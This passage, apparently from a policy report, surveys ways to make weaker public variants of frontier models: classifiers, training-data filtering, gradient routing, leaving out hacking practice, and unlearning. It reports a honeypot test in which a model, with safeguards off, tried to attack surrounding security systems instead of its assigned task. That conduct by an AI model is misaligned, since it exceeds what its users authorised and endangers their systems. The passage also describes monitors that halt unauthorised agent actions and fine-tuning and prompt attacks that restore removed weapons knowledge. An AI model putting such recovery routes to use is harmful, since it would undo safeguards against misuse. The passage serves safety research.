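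A classifier does not reduce the computation that went into training a model, so a developer cannot bring a model such as Fable 5 below a computing limit by adding one. Distilled variants are harder to judge, because training one may use far less computation than training the full model did, and the result can depend on whether regulators count both. The Commission's power to designate models by capability is useful here, because a small model can learn dangerous capabilities from a large one.

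The EU's Code of Practice, which Anthropic has signed, adds more detailed duties. According to CMS, signatories must complete a full assessment and mitigation of systemic risk two weeks before they put a model on the market. This timing works well against misuse of a reduced variant, because the assessment comes before any customer can try to break the safeguards. It is less useful for a full model that stays inside the company, because the deadline applies only to models that are put on the market.

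Anthropic has also proposed a U.S. federal law under which developers would publish a system card when they deploy a model and update the card if they "substantially" modify the model. That wording fits fine-tuning or unlearning, which change the weights. Removing a classifier would leave the weights unchanged but could give the public access to a much more dangerous product, so lawmakers would have to decide whether it also counts as a substantial modification.

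### Misuse and the model's own behaviour

The difference between misuse and a model's own behaviour explains most of these results. Anthropic relied on it in May 2025 when deciding which attackers its security standard had to stop. For biological weapons, it worried that large numbers of people might get an unguarded model, which it thought more likely through a universal jailbreak than through theft. For automated AI research, it worried that AI systems would commit sabotage inside the company, which it noted does not generally depend on anyone stealing the weights. Premise 1 describes the biological case well but the research case poorly.

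A model can do harm without a malicious user. OpenAI tested this by taking the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation and adding "honeypots", tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the assigned task. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. In real use, the person assigning such a task could be an authorized security worker, and checking their identity and intentions would not reveal that the model was about to attack something else.

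Releasing a reduced variant can add to this kind of risk. When Anthropic made the Mythos 5 weights generally available as Fable 5, it had to consider whether the model might undermine research at other well-funded AI developers or decisions inside major governments. Neither danger had applied to the restricted Mythos Preview. Fable 5's classifiers made it less useful to a bioterrorist, but its wide release put it in many more places where people might rely on it. Anthropic still rated the overall risk from misaligned actions as very low, though higher than for models before Mythos Preview.

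Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) claims that misalignment is less likely to cause a catastrophe through outside use than through internal use. If so, releasing Fable 5 adds fairly little danger and withholding it has fairly little benefit, because most of the risk comes from internal work that continues whichever version the public gets.

Automated research is a mixed case, because outsiders could also use a model to speed up AI development. Anthropic worried that Fable 5 would help other developers build powerful systems without matching safeguards. It therefore added a classifier that blocks requests for a narrow range of work, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. Its apps send blocked requests to an Opus model. This reduces what competitors can get from Fable 5, but Anthropic's own researchers can still use the full model for the same work,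 so premise 1 covers only the risk from helping others.

Developers can also add safeguards against a model's own behaviour to a public version, but these have to detect different things from safeguards against misuse. For Astra, OpenAI runs classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop work that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT, the user may then have to review the action before the model continues, while tasks sent through the API stop. OpenAI uses similar monitoring on its internal deployments, because an employee's harmless request could lead to the same unauthorised action as a customer's. It does not regard monitoring as a substitute for good alignment, and it aims for future models to behave well enough that the monitoring never has to stop their work.

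## Filtering training data so that dangerous knowledge is never learned

Anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would have Mythos 5. A developer can keep dangerous knowledge of a particular subject from thieves by removing the text that teaches it from the training data, so that the weights never contain it. Of the ways to make a reduced variant, filtering has the best experimental support for premise 3 of the release argument, that the reduction survives determined adversaries. But the experiments used fairly small models and harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge, and a developer has to decide to filter before it knows what its model can do.

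### How a filter works

A pretraining collection can contain hundreds of millions of documents, and it would cost far too much to have a capable model read them all. Developers can start with a cheap test and save the expensive one for the documents it flags. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter of this kind for knowledge related to biological weapons. It works as follows:

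1. A language model draws up a list of specialist terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to such weapons.
2. A simple program searches every document in the collection for those terms. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of them and go straight into the training set.
3. A small classifier, fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled examples, reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted material.
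4. The program removes every document that scores above a chosen cut-off.
5. The developer pretrains a model from scratch on what is left.

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by the research group that led the project, reports that the list had about 6,000 terms and the collection had over 400 million documents. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, and the classifier required less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

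The classifier is meant to keep harmless text that a word search alone would remove. An article on washing lettuce, for example, may mention pathogens and a few bacteria, so a word search would remove it along with a paper on making a virus spread more easily. The developer chooses the classifier's cut-off, and a stricter one catches more dangerous text but also removes more ordinary biology.

It is hard to tell in advance whether a classifier is good enough. Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) compared six ways of spotting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they got language models to write harmful and harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written rules, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of harmful documents caught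 with the share of flags that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. Running Sonnet on all the training data would have cost too much. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94, so they tried having it flag documents and Sonnet check the flags.

The two-step version did worse than the small model alone. Models trained on text it had filtered even scored slightly higher on weapons questions than models trained with no filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differed too much from the invented ones. So a developer can't rely on a classifier's test score and has to train a model on the filtered text to find out whether the filter worked.

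### What the filtered models failed to learn

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The last 50 billion came from more specialised, higher-quality text and formed a finishing stage. Their strong filter used only the word list and removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage and 9.36% from the finishing stage. Their weak filter did the same in the main stage but added the classifier in the finishing stage and removed 4.96% of documents there. The filtered models saw some of the remaining text more than once so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

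The test questions came from WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice set about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. A model could score 46% on the original set by always picking the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test in which they gave the model one answer at a time and compared the probabilities it assigned to them. Guessing scores about 25% on either test.

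| Model | Weapons-related biology, options shown | Weapons-related biology, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

With the answer options hidden, the strong filter reduced the model's score to the level of guessing. With the options shown, it removed about 42% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, and the weak filter removed half. Filtering did little harm to general ability. The weak filter's better average comes almost entirely from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, so it is probably not a benefit of filtering biology.

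Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues reduced a medium-sized model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because accuracy fell from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points above chance. They found no significant drop in general knowledge, code, prose or harmless chemistry and biology, but the mathematics results were noisy.

The two experiments show that a developer can remove much of a model's knowledge of one subject without noticeably damaging its knowledge of most others. Neither can show that filtering would bring a model back below a threshold such as CB-1, which concerns practical help for someone with basic training. The questions test recall of facts, and a model that gets 43% of them right without filtering was almost certainly nowhere near the threshold.

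### Putting the knowledge back

An attacker who has the weights can try to teach the model the knowledge that was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights). The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards added after training within several hundred steps.

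O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. Circuit breaking wore off quickly even when the fine-tuning text was ordinary Wikipedia articles, which left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The filtered models did worse than the circuit-broken ones in only one kind of attack, in which testers altered the model's internal signals while it answered multiple-choice questions. The researchers also tried teaching filtered models false biology, but this gave no convincing benefit and often raised scores on weapons-related questions.

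Ten thousand training steps is not very many, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run a hundred could run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think good training text would be harder to get, since the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to make. That might be too expensive for the undergraduate in Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, but not for the team with millions of dollars described in CB-2.

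An attacker can also put the missing facts in the prompt, which takes far fewer resources. O'Brien and colleagues made 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract before answering. Circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstract, so the two methods complement each other. However, no combination withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt containing the answer.

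A model connected to a search engine could look up the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues argue that such a model may add little danger, because a person could run the same search without it. That is a fair point about facts, but it is weaker when someone has found the right paper and can't make the method work. A model that reads the paper with them might explain what went wrong. The test did not measure that kind of help, because each abstract made its question easy even for a non-expert.

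For a model with closed weights, the same weakness can be useful. The developer could connect the filtered model to a database of the removed material only for vetted biologists.

### Larger models and finer filters

Leading models are much larger than these, so it matters whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested this on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They filtered out medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to keep knowledge of biology.

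Researchers have compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. Models can learn a subject from brief mentions of it, as GPT-2 did when it picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. A document filter has to discard the whole document to remove one such phrase, whereas a token filter replaces the phrase with a placeholder and keeps the rest.

Rathi and Radford calculated how much computation a model trained on unfiltered text would need to predict medical text as badly as their filtered models did. Matching the largest document-filtered model would take about a thirtieth of the computation used to train it, and matching the largest token-filtered model would take less than a seven-thousandth. The gap grew with model size under both methods. After token filtering, the largest model scored close to chance on two medical exams and lost a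 little knowledge of biology, but it kept its knowledge of other sciences and its general knowledge.

Token filtering also made it easier to teach the model to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the model declined them twice as often as an unfiltered one, without declining noticeably more of the other questions. By contrast, the model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A developer can therefore filter out a subject and still train the model to decline questions about it, which is safer than having it make up an answer.

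Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend with models of up to 5 billion weights, using real papers on cybersecurity and nuclear physics along with specialised code. Filtering set larger models back further on the removed subjects, while performance on the remaining subjects declined little. They suggest that small models get most of their improvement on any subject from general language patterns, which ordinary text also teaches, while larger models gain more from the specialised text. They trained only one model of each type at the two largest sizes.

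Two findings make it risky to extend this trend to the largest models. First, in Rathi and Radford's experiments, attackers could restore a larger model's medical knowledge with less fine-tuning relative to its original training, although token filtering still held up about 13 times better than unlearning. Second, *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that a roughly constant number of malicious examples can influence a model of any size. If the same holds for dangerous knowledge, a filter that misses 1% of dangerous documents becomes less adequate as the training data grows, because it lets more of them through.

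Models trained on biological data instead of ordinary language may also respond differently to filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) treats this as an open question, training protein models of several sizes on differently filtered data and measuring how much computation it takes to restore the ability that filtering removed.

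### Storing dangerous knowledge where it can be deleted

A developer that used filtering would have to pretrain twice to offer a reduced variant to the public and a full model to vetted biologists. Knowledge localisation is an attempt to produce both from one run. The training program steers whatever the model learns from dangerous text into a marked part of the network, which the developer can later delete.

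Gradients are calculations that determine how to adjust each of a model's weights after a batch of training text. Gradient routing applies only some of these adjustments, depending on what the text is about. *Gradient Routing* (2024) tested this on a model with 0.7 billion weights, routing the adjustments for 20 tokens such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine" to a small block of the model. The researchers deleted the block, then retrained the model on virology to see whether the knowledge came back. Its prediction error was still 0.182 higher on weapons-related biology and 0.032 higher on general educational text.

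Shilov and colleagues refined the method as selective gradient masking, which sorts text into three groups. Text clearly about the dangerous subject changes only the marked part of the network. For clearly harmless text, the program switches the marked part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Uncertain text trains the whole network as usual. In their main experiment, the marked part included only one of the 32 attention heads in each layer (the components that relate tokens to one another) and 64 of the 4,096 units in the layer's other main component.

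Localisation's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates mistakes in labelling. Once the marked part of the model has begun to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes that part. Shilov and colleagues demonstrated this by removing Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was about as capable in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

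They then removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the knowledge took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same number as for a model trained on data strictly filtered to also remove medicine, chemistry and environmental science. A model treated with RMU, a well-known unlearning method, recovered the knowledge in 50 steps.

Localisation makes training less efficient. The penalty is the share of training computation that an ordinary model could do without and still perform as well. It was about 5% for general knowledge and 38% for medicine, chemistry and environmental science. In those three fields, the penalty was 7% for a filter that removed only biology articles and 67% for the strict filter. Even 5% is a substantial sum for a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

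Even before the deletion, the full model with the strictest masking was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less computation, so a biologist with vetted access would have little use for it. Looser masking made the full model considerably better at biology, and the deletion still removed much of the knowledge.

Roland and colleagues went further and gave each sensitive subject its own removable module. A layer's output is

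h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in),

where h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the main component, the other Eᵢ are the modules, and each mᵢ is 1 if that component is on and 0 if it is off. The main component always stays on. With four modules (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language), a developer can offer 2⁴ = 16 versions of one model. In their test with 800 million weights, a single training run closely matched five separately filtered models at a fifth of the cost.

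Their method did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete. On a scale where 1 means the model learned the removed subjects as well as an unfiltered model, the method scored 0.60 with half the labels missing, while filtering scored 0.85. Roland and colleagues have not tested how post-training affects the separation, though they acknowledge that it could erode it. This gap is important because every model that a company sells has been through post-training.

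Localisation leaves the developer with a full model to protect, which filtering before a single training run does not. If the developer keeps the virology module on its servers for approved customers, premise 5 applies again. If it publishes the weights, it must delete the module first, because a module that is only switched off remains in the file and anyone could switch it back on.

### Where filtering does not help

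Filtering cannot fix a model that has already crossed a threshold. By the time Anthropic found that it could not rule out CB-1 for Mythos 5, filtering would have meant pretraining a new model at full cost. Localisation has the same limitation, since the developer has to specify the dangerous subject before training starts. Both methods suit dangers that a developer can foresee, such as biological weapons. They are less effective against abilities that a model learns through practice in post-training, including much of its hacking skill.

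The loss of useful science is also hard to reverse. If a classifier on a released model blocks too much, the developer can adjust it for the next release, but a developer that has filtered too much biology out of the training data has to teach the model the missing material or start again. Shilov and colleagues report that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* had a precision of only 44% when set to catch 98% of the target material, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Better classifiers would remove less harmless material, but they cannot help when the same knowledge has both useful and dangerous applications. Vaccine researchers and weapon makers, for example, both need to understand how a virus infects cells.

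Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed attempts to make models less toxic by removing toxic text from their training data, and found that filtered models were sometimes easier to provoke into producing toxic text than unfiltered ones. They suggest that a model learns precise scientific facts from a small number of documents, which a filter can find, while rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular facts. If they are right, filtering can help with thresholds for weapons but will do much less to prevent sabotage by the model itself. Chen and colleagues propose removing research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive people or carry out sabotage, but they did not test this in their experiment.

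Outsiders have had little evidence for judging companies' claims that they filter training data. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned removing harmful text from their training data, but none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. If a developer publishes the weights of a filtered model, others can run the fine-tuning attack themselves, as they can with the *Deep Ignorance* models. If the weights are closed, premise 4 depends on the developer letting outside testers fine-tune the variant before release.

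## Leaving hacking skills out of training

Filtering removes facts, but much of a model's hacking skill comes from practice in post-training. The model attempts attacks and revises the ones that fail, over thousands of exercises. A developer can leave out these exercises, as Anthropic says it has done for several Claude models it sells to the public.

Hacking skills are hard to leave out of training because ordinary programming exercises teach many of them. Like an attacker, a model that repairs customers' software has to read unfamiliar code, work out why it crashes and persist through failed attempts.

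Some hacking skills are further from ordinary programming than others. The research organisation Epoch AI distinguishes between discovering a vulnerability (a weakness in software) and developing an exploit (an attack that uses it). Suppose a program sets aside memory for 100 characters but never checks how many the user types. Someone who notices that a longer input spills into neighbouring memory and crashes the program has discovered a vulnerability. To exploit it, an attacker has to choose the extra characters precisely enough to make the program run the attacker's commands instead of crashing. Programmers routinely look for crashes but rarely write exploits, so leaving hacking practice out of training should weaken a model's ability to develop exploits more than its ability to discover vulnerabilities.

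### From Mythos Preview to Opus 5

Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and found that it could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself. In April, Anthropic offered the model only to partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. It said its *Responsible Scaling Policy* had not required these restrictions. The policy has no cyber threshold, so the closest thing to one is the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic judged too high for general release.

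Anthropic released Opus 4.7, whose cyber abilities it had experimented with reducing, about a week later. The results look roughly as one would hope, with better coding and no gain in cyber ability. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that the model scored 64.3% on a demanding programming test, up from 53.4% for Opus 4.6. Thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* reports that it scored 73% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws from a short description, compared with 74% for Opus 4.6.

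Equal scores don't prove that the experiment worked, though. Testing that requires comparing Opus 4.7 with a version trained in the usual way. Moonshot published that kind of comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Anthropic described a simpler approach when it launched Opus 5 in July. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, it said it had "intentionally avoided" training either that model or Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Anthropic had not mentioned this in the cyber chapter of its system card for Opus 4.8. For Sonnet 5, a smaller model released on 30 June, it said that it "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks. That claim is slightly weaker, because a developer could truthfully make it without checking whether some of its programming exercises teach cyber skills.

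### What the tests measure

Anthropic built its Firefox 147 test from a project with Mozilla, in which Opus 4.6 searched the browser for flaws. Anthropic reports that the model found 22 vulnerabilities in February 2026, more than Mozilla had received from all sources in any month of 2025. Mozilla fixed the flaws used in the test in Firefox 148.

In the test, a model receives crashes from the older version, sorted into 50 categories, and a copy of the browser's JavaScript engine. The model has to read a secret and copy it to another directory, which ordinary JavaScript cannot do. A working exploit scores 1, gaining control of a register (one of the processor's small storage slots) scores 0.5, and no progress scores 0. Each model gets five attempts per category, or 250 in all.

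This is mainly a test of exploitation because the model starts with the crashes. It is also easier than attacking a real user, since the engine runs without the browser's sandbox and other defences. The 221 successes need not all be different exploits. Anthropic found that almost all of Mythos Preview's successful attempts used the same two bugs, whichever category the model had started from. Removing those bugs cut its rate of full exploits from 72.4% to 4.4%, according to *Firefox 147*, a summary of Anthropic's charts. The published Firefox results for Opus 5 and Mythos 5 come from the version with both bugs left in, so part of the difference between the two models' results may be due to how reliably each exploits a few easy targets.

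Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test covers both skills. It uses open-source programs from a Google project that looks for flaws by feeding software many unusual inputs. The model gets about 830 starting points in 228 software projects, with no hint about where a flaw might be. The model scores 0.2 for causing a memory-related crash and more for each step toward controlling the program, up to 1 for redirecting what the program does next.

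The table gives the results with safeguards off, from the system cards for Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

| Model | Firefox: working exploit | Firefox: at least partial progress | OSS-Fuzz: any flaw found | OSS-Fuzz: targets with full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.8% | 68.8% | 38.5% | 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0% | 13.2% | 54.5% | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 52.4% | 87.2% | 79.4% | 4 |
| Mythos Preview | 70.8% | 86.8% | 76.7% | 12 |
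| Mythos 5 | 88.4% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 13 |

Opus 4.8 produced 22 working Firefox exploits, Opus 5 produced 131 and Mythos 5 produced 221, according to Anthropic's Opus 5 card. Opus 4.7 produced about three.

### Why the skill grew anyway

Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them, which is the skill one would expect a lack of practice to weaken. But Opus 5 also produced six times as many Firefox exploits as its predecessor, even though Anthropic says it avoided cyber training for both models.

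The improvement extended beyond two Firefox bugs. ExploitBench, a test by outside researchers, uses 41 flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and leaves several of the engine's defences switched on. Opus 4.8 produced two exploits that let it run any code, Opus 5 produced 99, and Mythos 5 produced 132.

Anthropic attributes the gains to general improvement. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had reached a similar view of Mythos Preview after a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also completed a simulated attack on a company network. The Decoder reports that AISI considered such abilities a by-product of progress in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If that is right, a developer that wants to keep hacking ability down would eventually have to limit the coding ability that customers pay for.

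The omitted training's share of the remaining gap is harder to estimate. Mythos models are larger, and thezvi thinks their size explains why Mythos Preview was ahead of the usual trend. But Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes Opus 5 as close to Fable 5 in general intelligence, and Anthropic found it comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research. Since Opus 5 is nearly level in other areas but well behind on exploits, it probably lacks something specific. This is an inference from the pattern of scores, because there is no version of Opus 5 that had the omitted training to compare it with.

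The gap also depends on how long the models work. ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn known flaws in real software into working attacks, using 869 cases. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi points out that Opus 5 stayed close to Mythos 5 with two hours per case but fell behind with six. The longer test is more relevant to a serious attacker, who could leave a model running for days.

Leaving hacking skills out of Opus 5's training may have done very little to limit its ability to attack badly maintained networks. AISI tested an early version on simulated networks with outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, where an attacker has to combine many known kinds of weakness. Opus 5 completed one simulated company attack in eight of ten attempts. On a better-protected network, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, but it completed fewer steps on average than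 the two Mythos models. AISI judged all three similarly capable of attacking small, weakly secured company networks once they had access. The simulations had no human defenders, and nobody acted on the alarms.

A different test of long operations did show a gap. On nine scenarios from the security company Irregular, which include monitoring that responds to the attacker, Opus 5 succeeded 33.7% of the time, compared with 47.0% for Mythos 5 and 24.4% for Opus 4.8. Leaving out hacking skills may therefore matter more when an attacker faces an active defence, but nine scenarios are too few to be sure.

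### Holding a model below a fixed line

Premise 2 of the release argument requires the variant to give outsiders no more capability than a model already judged acceptable. A variant can be weaker than the newest Mythos model and still fail this requirement, because the newest Mythos model keeps improving. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests that Anthropic reported for it, but this did not make Opus 5 less dangerous.

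Opus 5 came out three and a half months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and it had already caught up with that model in several respects. It found flaws in slightly more OSS-Fuzz targets and made at least partial progress on Firefox about equally often. On ExploitBench it averaged 10.14 of 16 possible steps toward a full exploit, against 9.90 for Mythos Preview, though the difference is small and the two models had different numbers of attempts. Opus 5 still completed fewer attacks, with 52.4% against 70.8% on Firefox and four full scores against twelve on OSS-Fuzz.

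Leaving hacking skills out of training therefore seems much more likely to delay those skills than to cap them. The delay was under four months for finding flaws and longer for exploiting them. How much longer is uncertain, but the remaining gap is probably small, because this line of models went from about three Firefox exploits to 131 between April and July.

Sonnet 5, however, offers some evidence that leaving hacking practice out of training can lower a model's score on a particular test even as the model improves generally, at least in a smaller model. It was better at programming than Sonnet 4.6, yet it reproduced only 52.7% of the flaws in CyberGym, down from 65.2%. But the share of OSS-Fuzz targets in which it found a flaw rose from 31.6% to 54.5%.

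The later Opus 5.5 was somewhat worse than Mythos 5.2 at rediscovering published flaws. This fits the earlier pattern of a modest gap in discovery, but it does not measure exploitation. The scores are also weak evidence about omitting hacking skills, because they do not show whether Anthropic kept cyber tasks out of Opus 5.5's training as it had for Opus 5.

Anthropic supplemented omission in Opus 5 with classifiers much like Fable 5's, while allowing everyone to search source code for flaws. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that the company expected about 85% fewer interventions than with Fable 5. Combining the two seems the best use of omission, because someone who gets past the classifiers on Opus 5 reaches a model that is worse than Mythos 5 at finishing exploits, so each classifier failure does less harm.

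### What outsiders cannot check

*Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic did not disclose Opus 5's size, architecture, or training data and methods. Anthropic said it avoided "cyber tasks", but its statement doesn't make clear which tasks count. Fixing a memory error, for example, is ordinary programming, but training on it also teaches a model to recognize and trigger such errors. Outsiders would need to see the list of exercises to know whether Anthropic left out all security work or only explicit attacks.

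The statement also concerns what the model practised, but a model can learn about exploits from pretraining text alone. Anthropic says it cleaned and filtered Opus 5's data, but its description does not specify whether it removed writing about exploits. Anthropic did not explain in the Opus 4.7 launch announcement how it had tried to reduce that model's cyber abilities.

Mistakes in published results also make checking harder. In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.8 had failed on only 38.5% of OSS-Fuzz targets and concluded that Sonnet 5 was slightly less capable than Opus 4.8. The cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 show that 38.5% was the success rate, so Sonnet 5 found flaws in more targets than Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was still far better on Firefox, so the error does not change Anthropic's overall ranking.

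The largest unknown for premise 3, on determined adversaries, is how quickly someone with the weights could train the missing skill back in. Material for hacking practice is easier to get than the specialised biology text that someone attacking a filtered model would need. ExploitGym is public, and its cases include real vulnerable software and a secret that the model can capture only by breaking in, so a computer can do much of the scoring. An attacker would still need the computing power and expertise to run reinforcement learning on a very large model, which rules out most criminals but not a state that had stolen the weights. Outside testers could train Opus 5 on such exercises and count how many it needs to match Mythos 5, but only if Anthropic let them train the model as well as question it.

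## Removing knowledge after training by unlearning

Unlearning trains a finished model a little further to remove its knowledge of one subject. A developer can therefore use it on a model that has already turned out to be over a threshold, whereas filtering data or leaving out hacking practice has to be done before the developer knows how dangerous the model will be. Unlearning also takes little compute. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tried runs of only 150 to 500 adjustments to the weights.

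Researchers have often restored most of the supposedly lost knowledge by training unlearned models a little further. Unlearning can therefore help support premise 2 of the release argument, that the variant gives outsiders no more than an accepted model does, as long as they can only type questions. It does much less to support premise 3, on determined adversaries, if they can train the model themselves.

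### What it means to forget

The forget set is the text that a developer wants its model to forget. Perfect unlearning would produce the same model as training from scratch on everything except the forget set. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses this standard, under which unlearning succeeds if the new model behaves similarly to the retrained one. By the same standard, a model that unlearns how to weaponise a virus should still know how cells divide, because a model that had never read about weaponising a virus would still know this.

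Two models can behave alike even though one still contains the knowledge, so Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a stricter standard for the weights themselves. In their example, if unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the weights should look the same as they would if it had been founded in 1949, apart from random variation in training. Formally, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, Y is the founding year, and I is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. When it is zero, no method can recover the year from the weights.

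Early research on unlearning was mostly about privacy and aimed to erase specific records. Removing a whole subject is harder, because no developer has a complete list of the passages a model learned it from. Li and colleagues wanted a method that could remove all knowledge of the subject using only a sample of dangerous text.

### Representation misdirection

Li and colleagues' method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), works on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next. It scrambles them when the text is dangerous and preserves them when it isn't. It trains the model to minimise

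L = L_forget + α · L_retain,

where

L_forget = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over tokens t in the forget set,

L_retain = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over tokens t in the retain set.

Here h(t) is the chosen layer's activations for token t in the model under training, and h₀(t) is the same layer's activations in the original model. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction, which the program picks once at the start. The number c sets how large the scrambled activations should be, and α sets how much weight to give preserving everything else. The retain set is ordinary text, in this case from Wikipedia.

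The forget term pulls the chosen layer's activations for every dangerous passage toward the same large, meaningless vector, which leaves later layers little usable information. The retain term penalises any change in the activations for ordinary text. The activations for a question about culturing yeast should therefore stay almost the same, while those for a question about making anthrax should become noise. The program adjusts only the chosen layer and the two before it, which saves memory on large models.

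The size of the scrambled activations mattered more than their direction. An earlier version of the method steered the model toward what Li and colleagues considered a novice's activations, but they found that it worked because it made the activations larger, and that a random direction worked as well. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) suggests that the target size c must exceed the normal size of the model's activations on the forget set. It proposes setting the target for each passage in proportion to the original size of its activations, so that developers need less trial and error to find a good value at each layer.

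RMU therefore disrupts the use of dangerous knowledge rather than trying to imitate a model that never had it. To scramble only the processing of text on the dangerous subject, the altered layers must still distinguish it from other text, which suggests that some trace of the subject remains.

### The WMDP test and the first results

The WMDP biology questions in the filtering experiments come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Li and colleagues published alongside RMU. The full set has 3,668 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to, is closely related to or forms part of the dangerous material, so that publishing the test would not help an attacker. The biology questions, for instance, cover published research on making existing pathogens spread more easily, and methods for reconstructing viruses.

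Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help much with a weapon. A high score is harder to interpret, since the model may know the facts and still be unable to combine them into a plan. To check whether the public questions represent more sensitive ones well, they also tested a model on 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. Its accuracy was similar on both sets, before and after unlearning.

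The table gives the accuracy of three models before and after RMU was applied to them. All three were among the best open models of their size in 2024. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

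Zephyr lost about 84% of its lead over random guessing on the biology test, and its general knowledge score fell by one percentage point. SCRUB, the most effective of three older methods at lowering the biology score, brought it down only to 43.8% and reduced the general knowledge score by seven points.

Unlearning also damaged knowledge close to the target, which the average score does not show. RMU greatly reduced scores on the general test's virology and computer security questions, including introductory ones, though scores on college biology and computer science held up. In a separate trial, Li and colleagues removed international and professional law from Zephyr, and its score on jurisprudence fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. A medical student asking about ordinary viruses could likewise get worse answers. Li and colleagues did not unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the gain in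 safety would justify the loss of general ability.

Newer methods do better on these scores. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower WMDP accuracy and slightly higher general-knowledge scores than RMU on Zephyr-7B and a smaller model, Phi-1.5B. But RMU had already brought WMDP accuracy close to guessing, and the more serious doubt is whether accuracy stays that low.

### Removed or only hidden

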